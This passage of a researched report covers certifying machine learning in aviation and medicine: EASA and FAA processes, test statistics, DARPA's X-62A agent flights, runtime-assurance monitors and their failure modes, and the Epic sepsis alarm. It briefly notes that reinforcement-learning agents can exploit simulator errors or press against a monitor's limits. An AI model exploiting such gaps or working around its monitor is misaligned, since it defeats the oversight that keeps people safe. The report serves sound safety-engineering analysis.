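4. **Collect the data and train.** Flight-test videos do not cover the whole domain, so the engineers add synthetic images from a simulator. They then train the network and document its structure and settings.
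5. **Verify the data and the trained model.** The engineers check the images against the data requirements. They test the network on new examples, on difficult ones such as a partly hidden receiver, and on how well it estimates its own uncertainty.
6. **Implement the model.** Programmers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, following DO-178C and DO-254.
7. **Verify it again on the target hardware.**

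This restores some of the traceability that machine learning removes. A reviewer who finds too few cloudy afternoons in the training set can trace the quota back to the requirement about clear and cloudy skies. But requirements can be traced only as far as the data, and a complete dataset doesn't guarantee that the network learned the right thing from it.

The trail can also contain mistakes. The Airbus example sorts images into the four lighting conditions by average brightness, which could hardly distinguish a cloudy morning from a cloudy afternoon. Reviewers are supposed to catch such errors when they validate the data requirements, but they are less likely to notice a condition that was left out.

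Engineers need the second verification because they train a model on powerful computers, with software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft. Converting the model can change its behaviour, as in the earlier rounding example. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that engineers cannot check the conversion by testing each program or chip separately, and have to compare the trained model with the implemented one after integration. Specialised neural-network chips add another step, because a compiler must translate the model for the chip. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) therefore treats proof that this translation preserves the model's meaning as a certification requirement.

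### How much a test set can establish

Suppose the engineers have finished training the refuelling network and want to estimate its error rate. They count an image as an error if the network misses an aircraft or draws a box in the wrong place. Let p be the true error rate and p̂ the rate they observe in n independent test images. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by ε or more:

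P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To come within 1 percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, the engineers set ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05. Solving for n gives ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,444.4, so they need 18,445 images. This number does not depend on the size of the network or how it was trained, so the test can give useful evidence about a component that nobody can inspect.

The calculation applies only to a fixed model that the engineers chose without looking at the test results. If they test 100 candidate networks on the same images and keep the best, the inequality has to hold for all 100 at once. The 40 in the formula becomes 4,000, and the number of images needed rises to 41,471. This is one reason to keep each image in a single dataset.

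The images must also be independent. At 25 frames per second, a camera records 18,445 frames in about 12 minutes, perhaps all of the same aircraft in the same light.

Most importantly, the samples have to come from the conditions of actual use. Suppose the network makes errors on 0.5 per cent of ordinary images and 20 per cent of images with a low sun behind the receiver. If 1 per cent of the test images have low sun, the error rate in the test is about 0.7 per cent. If 10 per cent of images in service have it, the error rate in service is about 2.5 per cent. The test estimate is then wrong by nearly twice the permitted margin, even though the test was large enough and the arithmetic was correct.

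The data quotas in the Airbus example create this kind of difference on purpose. They split the images evenly among four lighting conditions, which real refuelling flights are unlikely to match. If engineers know how often each condition occurs, they can correct for this by measuring the error rate in each one and weighting it by that frequency. To estimate each rate to within 1 percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, they would need 73,780 images in total. Synthetic images are harder to correct for, because if the same simulator supplies both the training and test images, the network can do well on the test by learning the simulator's peculiarities.

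Even if the network made no errors on the 18,445 images, the engineers could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, only that its error rate was no higher than about one in 6,200 images. A test of this size is far too small to show that a system meets aviation's target for catastrophic failures, which is about one per billion flight hours.

### What EASA's research project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for the hardest steps of the W. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding collisions with ACAS Xu. Their final report appeared in May 2024.

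In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues looked for ways to measure a dataset's completeness, meaning whether it covers the operating domain, and its representativeness, meaning whether its proportions match reality. They identified more than 15 factors that affect these properties. They report that none of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and that all of them gave vague information that experts had to interpret. Objective measurement is difficult because engineers would need to know the full extent and distribution of what the system will encounter, which is often what they are trying to find out.

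The two properties also conflict. Developers have to include extra examples of rare cases for a model to learn them, which makes the dataset less representative. The MLEAP contractors recommend documenting this trade-off and justifying it based on the operating domain. They consider the available methods reasonable for systems that sort inputs into categories, but much less adequate for others, such as those that transcribe speech.

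The project's results on generalisation are more discouraging. EASA's guidance calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can perform on new data than on the data its developers used. One way to get such a bound is to make it hold for every model that training could have produced, just as the earlier calculation had to hold for all 100 candidates. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each, so there are 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks. With that many candidates instead of 100, the calculation requires about 1.4 billion examples.

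Researchers have devised much tighter bounds than this crude one. Galibert and colleagues found that some gave precise results for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. All the bounds also depend on assumptions about data quality. The contractors suggest supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and analysis of individual errors. They point out that an accuracy of 95 per cent means little until someone examines how the 5 per cent of errors are distributed.

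The project found that engineers can usually verify robustness only locally, as in the ACAS Xu proofs about small neighbourhoods, except in special cases with few inputs. Statistical tests are easier to set up but cannot cover every input in a large space, and field trials give less confidence. The contractors recommend combining the methods and judge EASA's robustness requirements workable, but local proofs and samples together still leave much of the operating domain without a guarantee.

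### EASA's levels and proposed rules

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, without direct contact with the user or any link to a decision |
| 1: assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
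| 2: cooperation | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time |

These levels are separate from the A to E levels in DO-178C, which reflect how severe a failure could be. A system that only advises a pilot could still contribute to a serious accident. EASA asks for a realistic human role at every level, with suitable training, alerts and ways to override the system.

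EASA's first guidance was not binding. On 10 November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI. EASA based the rulemaking on its guidance for Levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal in 2026 would add this general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency as still moving towards those specific requirements.

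EASA is also extending its guidance to cases that the committee's standard does not yet cover. In June 2026 it released a draft that adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a component learns from rewards by trial and error. The consultation on the draft closed on 12 August.

### The FAA: learned and learning systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The first approvals will cover only frozen models.

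An estimate from 18,445 test images describes one fixed model. If the model changes after every flight, the estimate no longer describes the one on the aircraft. Freezing the model avoids this problem, but the environment can still change.

The FAA has used its approach to work through at least one case. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a calculation that needed more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose this function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, which puts the function at level D. Collins described the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy its existing rules and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document used to settle new certification questions.

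Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, see this as proof that existing processes can accommodate new algorithms. It is good evidence of that for simple, low-risk functions. But engineers can check a network that approximates a known calculation against that calculation, much as they can check ACAS Xu against its table, so the case is weaker evidence for recognising objects in camera images.

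The FAA has reservations about the planned standard because it focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties of each deployed system and show that the system meets them. These properties include the system's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain.

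This is a serious objection, since a developer can follow every step and still produce a poor model. But the draft does require performance tests, and the FAA's approach relies on an estimate of expected error that is only as good as the test data. The FAA also expects developers to show that their data covers the domain. Both approaches therefore depend on data completeness, which the MLEAP contractors could find no adequate way to measure.

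### What the first edition covers, and when it will appear

The first edition applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground-based air traffic systems. It covers models that developers train on examples labelled with the correct answers (supervised learning), provided training ends before deployment. Developers may use it for components up to level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA has taken a similar position for its first approvals.

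The first edition of the standard does not cover reinforcement learning, learning in service, information security or human factors, though the committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second edition. Of the three difficulties this report examines, the standard therefore deals mainly with complex designs. It partly addresses changing environments by requiring developers to state the operating domain, and it leaves the behaviour of human operators to other work.

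The standard's publication has been delayed. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more until mid-September. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. The publication target is now 31 December 2026, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft. Worked examples that the committee had planned for the second quarter of 2026 are now due in June 2027, along with a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Early users may have to apply the standard for several months without those examples.

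### Is the process workable, and is it enough?

The Airbus Defence and Space engineers found that they could apply the W-shaped process to both of their examples, the refuelling camera and a drone that recognises military targets. Their support for the process carries some weight because they wrote out actual requirements. But the examples are hypothetical, focus mainly on requirements and design, and include no results from a trained model. They show that engineers can follow the process on paper, but not that it produces safe components.

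de Cacqueray and colleagues also identify military problems that the civil process does not solve. A customer may keep details of its missions secret, so developers define the wrong operating domain or lack real data. An enemy may use decoys or jam the sensors. The target-recognition example requires decoys in 10 per cent of the images in most datasets and 40 per cent of those in the robustness test, but developers can include only the decoys they can imagine.

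New threats would require frequent updates, each of which might need a new certification. De Cacqueray and colleagues think the committee may have to adapt its framework to make recertification fast enough. Medical regulators face the same problem and can approve some planned updates in advance.

A more basic objection is that EASA's guidance sets high-level objectives without explaining in detail how to satisfy them. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) found this in *ML meets aerospace* when they applied the guidance to a small system that identifies the lights connected to an aircraft computer from their electrical properties. They followed the development process and met key certification objectives, but also found that many of the human-centred objectives did not apply to a system of this kind.

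They then examined the same system with the Overarching Properties, a framework that the FAA and NASA helped to develop. Assessors use it to check whether developers have defined the right behaviour, whether the system implements it correctly, and whether anything else in the system could cause unacceptable harm. They found several weaknesses in the safety argument. The test concerned EASA's 2024 guidance, and the committee's standard may provide more detail. Still, the results suggest that developers who complete a process should also have someone try to refute their conclusion.

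The military target recogniser's safety rating depends on which harms the safety assessment includes. The Airbus engineers rate it level E, with no safety effect, because it does not endanger the aircraft and a human operator decides what to do with its output. They still recommend learning assurance, to make the system more effective on its missions. But if the system labels a civilian truck as a missile launcher, safety depends on the operator noticing the mistake, and the standard's first edition does not cover the human factors that determine whether the operator notices it.

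## Machine-learned flight controllers in fighter aircraft

In December 2022, learned agents flew a full-size fighter jet over California. These programs repeatedly observe a situation and choose an action. Developers had trained them by reinforcement learning, which the first edition of the planned civil standard does not cover. The agents controlled the jet's flight path, so a mistake could destroy it. The US Air Force had not proved the agents safe, and relied on older equipment that could take control from them and on a pilot in the cockpit.

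### Training in a simulator

The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019. Its test problem was the dogfight, a close-range fight in which each pilot tries to get behind the other. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), DARPA first invited eight companies to enter their agents in a simulated tournament, the AlphaDogfight Trials. In August 2020 the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

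In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward after each action, and training adjusts it to increase the total it can expect:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the agent acts ten times a second and γ is 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

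An untrained agent almost never wins a dogfight, so rewarding only victories would teach it very little. Developers therefore use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for intermediate steps such as pointing the nose at the opponent. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entry with several policies (rules for choosing actions), each trained for one part of a fight, and another policy that selects among them as the fight develops. The teams practised against one another's agents, expert pilots, and simpler agents from DARPA, including one that behaved like a cruise missile.

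Reinforcement learning tries only a sample of possible fights, so it does not produce a complete table like the one for ACAS Xu. The reward and the simulator together are the closest thing to a specification, and either can be wrong.

### The gap between simulator and aircraft

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's performance in simulation and in reality. It is a form of distribution shift, and training can widen it. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) points out that the simulator supplies the physics, the observations and the reward, so an agent can learn to exploit any numerical error in it. For instance, if a simulated aircraft lost slightly too little speed in a hard turn, the agent would learn to favour hard turns.

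The gap can also come from how developers set up the training. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers trained a controller to fly a small aircraft into a target. The first real flights went badly, and the researchers could not tell whether the fault lay in the controller or in the system that located the target. They replaced the target with a virtual one, whose exact position was available to the software, and the controller then intercepted it. But every training run had ended at interception, so the controller had not been trained for what came next. In real flight the aircraft kept going, and in several engagements the controller put it into an aggressive manoeuvre to bring the target back into view.

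More simulated flights do not close the gap between simulation and real flight. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin trained a missile-evading agent in hours on billions of simulated missions. A billion missions without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below about three in a billion, but only in that simulator, and any error in its aerodynamics would be present in every mission. The same project tested monitoring programs that compare an agent's behaviour in the air with its behaviour in simulation, which is a more direct way to look for the problem.

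### Twenty-one flights and a dogfight

The Air Force Test Pilot School has used the two-seat X-62A VISTA for more than two decades. It is an F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft, so it already had a way to hand control to experimental software and take it back before a 2022 upgrade let it run machine-learned agents.

The upgrade left the aircraft's protection unchanged. According to The Air Current, a system proven in the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said every flight had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

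Between 1 and 16 December 2022, the team made 12 test flights with agents from ACE and from a second programme at AFRL, the Air Force Research Laboratory. The ACE agents, supplied by four organisations, dogfought simulated opponents, and AFRL's agents fought simulated opponents beyond visual range. Agents flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours, according to I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power*. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, or revise an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions some differences from the simulated results but no major problems.

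ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September the X-62A fought an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with the two aircraft flying nose to nose. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, which leaves a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a bad turn.

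The safety pilots could disconnect the agent at any time and never had to do so during the dogfights. That statement does not cover how often the automatic trips acted or what happened on the other flights. The Pentagon did not say who won when DefenseScoop asked, according to *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight. This figure probably describes mainly the ordinary software around the agents, since a network's weights are not lines of code. Developers of comparable airliner software would have to recheck the links between requirements, code and tests after each change. ACE could change its software faster because its safety case relied on the trips and the pilot, which stayed the same.

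The 21 flights provide little evidence of how reliable the agents were. Even if none had a serious failure, the team could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 13 per cent of such flights would have one. The agents also kept changing, so the flights cannot all count as evidence for any single version.

Kohler writes that the programme proved AI can be used safely in aerospace. More narrowly, it showed that a test team can safely fly an agent it does not trust. This was an achievement because the Air Force had previously barred machine learning from such work over the risk and the lack of independent control. Under MIL-STD-882E, independent safeguards can also move an agent out of the control categories that require analysis of its code.

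The tests were also easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face jamming, and that its opponents cooperated. The Air Force has since put agents into standard F-16s, with a switch that lets the pilot choose between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) plans to use these aircraft in multi-aircraft fights beyond visual range. Its programme manager said that many hard questions remain about how far anyone can trust AI in such combat.

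### Runtime assurance as an algorithm

The safety trips are an early version of runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control to a trusted backup when necessary. The safety net for ACAS Xu also used this method, and automatic ground-collision avoidance applies it to human F-16 pilots. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) see the method as a near-term route to certifying controllers that nobody can verify directly.

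The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. An aircraft diving at 100 metres per second from 50 metres above the ground has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish allowed states, in which the aircraft has not yet violated a limit, from safe states, in which it can still avoid violating one. The monitor has to keep the aircraft in the safe states.

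One common form of the method, which *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) calls a Simplex filter, runs the following loop many times a second:

1. Read the aircraft's state and the command that the agent wants to give.
2. Predict the aircraft's state one step later if it follows that command.
3. Check whether the backup controller could still recover from the predicted state without crossing a limit.
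4. If it could, pass the agent's command on unchanged. If not, use the backup controller's command.

Suppose that the limit is a minimum height, which pilots call a floor, and that the backup controller pulls the aircraft out of a dive. The aircraft is descending at 100 m/s. The recovery takes half a second to begin, during which the aircraft falls 50 metres. It then slows the descent by 30 m/s every second. The height an aircraft loses while it slows from a speed v at a rate a is v²/2a, which here is 10,000/60, or about 167 metres. The whole recovery needs:

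100 × 0.5 + 100² / (2 × 30) ≈ 217 metres

If the monitor runs ten times a second, the aircraft falls 10 metres between checks. When the agent commands a further descent at 300 metres above the floor, the monitor predicts a height of 290 metres at the next check. This is more than the 217 metres needed to recover, so the monitor allows the command. At 220 metres the predicted height is 210, which is too low, so the monitor switches to the backup immediately, with 3 metres to spare. At 200 m/s the recovery would need about 767 metres, so a single fixed warning height would be either too low for fast dives or higher than necessary for slow ones.

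The proof that this works starts by assuming that the backup could recover from the aircraft's present state. The monitor passes the agent's command only after checking that the backup could also recover from the next state. Otherwise, the backup takes over while recovery is still possible. Either way, the aircraft is recoverable at the next step, so the same argument applies at every step for the rest of the flight.

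This argument does not depend on how the agent works. The agent could be a neural network with a billion parameters or a person pushing the stick at random. The monitor and the backup need verification, but they are much simpler than the agent. Developers can retrain the agent every night without repeating that verification, so runtime assurance helps with frequent updates as well as complex designs. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the agent itself, in addition to runtime assurance.

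### What the proof takes for granted

The proof describes a model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the real aircraft departs from the model significantly. In the altitude example, the monitor may wait until the aircraft is 217 metres above the floor. Modest errors then have large effects:

| What is wrong | Height the recovery needs | How far the aircraft goes below the floor |
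|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 217 m | 0 m |
| The altimeter reads 50 m too high | 217 m | 50 m |
| The recovery starts after 1 second, not half a second | 267 m | 50 m |
| The recovery slows the descent at 20 m/s², not 30 | 300 m | 83 m |
| The descent rate is 120 m/s, but the sensor reads 100 | 300 m | 83 m |

Designers can allow for such errors by adding a margin or by assuming the worst values they consider possible. The wider the margin, the more often the monitor interrupts manoeuvres that would have been safe, which is a problem for an aircraft that has to manoeuvre hard to survive.

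The recovery must also end somewhere safe. Level flight at the floor is safe over a desert but not in front of a mountain. For an aircraft that can't stop in mid-air, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle in which it can keep flying, but someone has to know that the circle is clear of obstacles. The monitor usually checks the predicted path only at separate points, so it doesn't strictly prove that the path is safe between them. Its predictions also become less accurate the further ahead they go.

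A test on the X-62A shows how a guarantee can hold in the model and fail slightly in the air. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a monitor called Guardrails on five flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break its limits at 14 test points. Guardrails does not switch abruptly. It mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

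The weight λ is e^(−βh), where h is the smallest margin between the backup's predicted recovery and a limit, and the constant β sets how early the system intervenes. If h were in metres and β were 0.01, the pilot would keep over 99 per cent of control at a margin of 500 metres, 63 per cent at 100 metres and none at zero. The pilot tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within both limits.

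Another test limited the load factor, the force of a manoeuvre in multiples of gravity, to between 0.2 and 4 g. The model treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind and assumes that the load moves gradually towards the commanded value without overshooting it. In the model, limiting the command therefore guarantees a limit on the load. On the real aircraft, the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, which Singletary and colleagues attribute to a delay between the command and the aircraft's response. They count all 14 test points as successes, and an excess of that size is harmless in an F-16, but a similar departure from the model would matter if the limit were meant to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

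A human flew all these tests, so they do not show how Guardrails would work with a learned agent. An agent might behave differently from a pilot near a limit. For instance, if its training never included a monitor, it might press against the limit continually. The proof would still apply, but the backup would then control the aircraft for much of the flight.

On research aircraft, engineers can combine several protections. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed test, Have Leash, in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation behind a crewed one. A runtime monitor would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its area, safety trips would protect the aircraft, and a safety pilot could take over at any time. If the monitor's model was wrong, the safety trips and the pilot could still help prevent an accident.

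### Mistakes that break no limit

An agent can obey every limit and still turn the wrong way and get the aircraft shot down, or attack the wrong target. Runtime assurance works on variables such as height, speed and load factor. The full Guardrails model has eight of them, all describing the motion of its own aircraft, so none identifies another aircraft as an enemy or a friend. If a learned component labels an airliner as a bomber, the flight towards it may pass every check the monitor can make.

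Engineers can turn some rules of combat into limits. According to DefenseScoop, the ACE team tested whether the agents avoided collisions, respected weapons engagement zones and kept a clear line of fire. A monitor can check such rules if it has everyone's position. Deciding whether an aircraft in the zone is a legitimate target depends on sensors, intelligence and judgement, so the monitor would need another component to make that decision, and that component may itself be learned.

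The proof also depends on being able to recover from the agent's mistakes, which is not possible once a weapon has been fired. A backup controller can pull an aircraft out of a dive, but it cannot recall a missile. The only backup is to block the launch, and a monitor that did so in every uncertain case could leave the aircraft defenceless. The recovery that Guardrails uses, a level 180-degree turn, is a sensible way to stay inside a test range but could be fatal with an enemy behind.

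### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force wants uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, said that the success of ACE contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. He also argued that because machines react so much faster than people, a person can supervise an AI in combat but will lose if they try to intervene. On this view, a safety pilot is useful in testing but not much use in combat. An uncrewed jet also has no seat for a safety pilot, so its last safeguard must be automatic or depend on an operator's radio link.

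The programme divides the software into layers. Flight controls keep the aircraft in the air, and mission autonomy decides where it goes and what it does there. A government standard for the connection between them lets the Air Force combine products from different companies. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes a flight of more than four hours in which a General Atomics YFQ-42A ran Collins Aerospace mission software on General Atomics' flight controls. An operator on the ground sent mission commands, and the aircraft flew itself.

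Runtime assurance works well when the mission software is separate from the flight controls. If the flight controls block any command that would endanger the aircraft, a company can replace the mission software without a new proof that the aircraft will stay in the air. According to Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025), the Air Force wants to improve this software continually and combines the manufacturers' tests with independent evaluation at Edwards Air Force Base and trials by an operational unit in Nevada.

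Dividing the software between companies also creates new sources of error, because each company must make assumptions about the other's product. For example, the mission software might plan a turn for an aircraft with empty weapon bays when the aircraft is carrying missiles. Each program may meet its own specification while the combination fails. Only tests of the complete aircraft, or a very careful description of how the programs connect, would reveal the mismatch, and a change of mission software could reintroduce it.

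### The crash of 6 April 2026

A General Atomics YFQ-42A drone crashed on 6 April 2026, shortly after taking off from the company's airfield at Gray Butte, near Palmdale, California. Geekweek's *Katastrofa drona przyszłości. YFQ-42A spadł z nieba tuż po starcie* reported that nobody was hurt and that the company suspended YFQ-42A flights while it and the Air Force investigated.

General Atomics traced the accident to the autopilot, which had made a miscalculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flight tests after safety reviews, according to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president told Aviation Week that the fault lay in a new high-performance autopilot the company had developed for this prototype. None of these accounts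 identifies a learned component as the cause. The explanation comes from the manufacturer, which has an interest in presenting the fault as limited and already repaired, but it also had to satisfy the Air Force, which was about to choose which aircraft to produce.

An autopilot uses the weight to calculate how much lift the aircraft needs, and the centre of gravity to calculate how far a movement of the control surfaces will raise or lower the nose. If either value is wrong, the autopilot gives the wrong commands, and shortly after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

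The same error would undermine runtime assurance. In the altitude example, a recovery at 30 m/s² requires lift of about four times the aircraft's weight. If the aircraft were 20 per cent heavier than its computer believed, the same lift would slow the descent at only about 23 m/s². The recovery would then need 264 metres and not 217. The monitor would have made the right decision for a lighter aircraft, and the backup would fly the real one 47 metres below the floor. (These figures are an illustration and do not come from the accident.)

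Nothing in the accounts suggests that a monitor failed in this crash, or that one was controlling the aircraft. But any recovery would have to go through the flight controls, which did fail. Runtime assurance makes the safety of the learned part depend on the conventional part, which can itself be new and contain errors. Engineers had known the X-62A's safety trips for more than twenty years before they connected a learned agent. The YFQ-42A, by contrast, had first flown the previous August, with an autopilot designed for it. The approach that made the X-62A flights low risk therefore does not automatically transfer to a new aircraft, whose developers still need ordinary, thorough verification of the conventional flight controls.

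The repair is a point in favour of conventional software, since engineers could find one faulty calculation, correct it and fly again.

The Air Force awarded a production contract in June. GA-ASI (2026), the General Atomics division that builds the YFQ-42A, announced that the type fired its first missile in November, when one of the aircraft released an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert. According to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, earlier flights with inert weapons checked the aircraft's handling, its data link with the weapon, and whether it carried out the operator's commands precisely. These flights were sensible preparation because releasing a missile changes an aircraft's weight and balance, which the maker had blamed for an earlier loss.

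Its competitor, Anduril's YFQ-44A, had fired the same type of missile in July. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that in that test, software searched for the target and calculated the course, and a person on the ground gave the order to fire. Both aircraft fired at digital targets. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports that the November shot took place in secluded airspace, where no real aircraft could be mistaken for the target.

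## A sepsis alarm in changing hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is software that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can be fatal. Its developer, Epic Systems, also makes the electronic records system that many American hospitals use, and hundreds of hospitals have adopted the alarm. A hospital has to treat whoever arrives, whereas test teams could choose the airspace and opponents for a learned flight controller. The hospital's patients may therefore differ from those in the developer's data and may change from month to month.

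Every 15 minutes, the software calculates a score for each patient from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert (MedCity News, 2021). A lower threshold produces more alerts but may miss fewer patients.

Version 1, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Epic says hospital administrators can see the whole formula. This design is much easier to inspect than a neural network, so the alarm shows how evidence from one setting can fail to apply in another even when the design is simple.

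### One correct alert in eight

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7 per cent.

The Michigan team first measured discrimination, which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic's documents and earlier studies with its customers gave 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63.

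They then looked at what happened at the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The alarm's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33 per cent. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it stayed silent, was 83 per cent. It flagged 18 per cent of all patients, and only 12 per cent of those it flagged had sepsis. That share depends on three quantities:

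share of alerts that are right = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

With Michigan's figures, this is:

(0.066 × 0.33) / (0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.17) ≈ 0.12

Most of the alerts were false mainly because sepsis was rare. There were 14 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, and the alarm flagged 17 per cent of those without it, so false alerts far outnumbered correct ones. Even if the alarm had caught every case, only 29 per cent of its alerts would have been correct. For half of its alerts to be correct while it still caught a third of the cases, it could have flagged only about 2 per cent of patients without sepsis.

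An alert is also of little use if the doctor is already treating the patient. The alarm flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have improved.

Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that hospitals should tune the model before they use it. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but the alarm already missed two thirds of the cases and would then have missed more. The threshold also can't explain the discrimination of 0.63, because that measure compares patients' scores without one.

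### What the developer had measured

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, but he did not think its analysis was wrong.

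This problem arises when the data is the only specification of what a system should do. Hospitals wanted to be alerted to sepsis before their doctors noticed it, but the data came from cases that doctors had already noticed.

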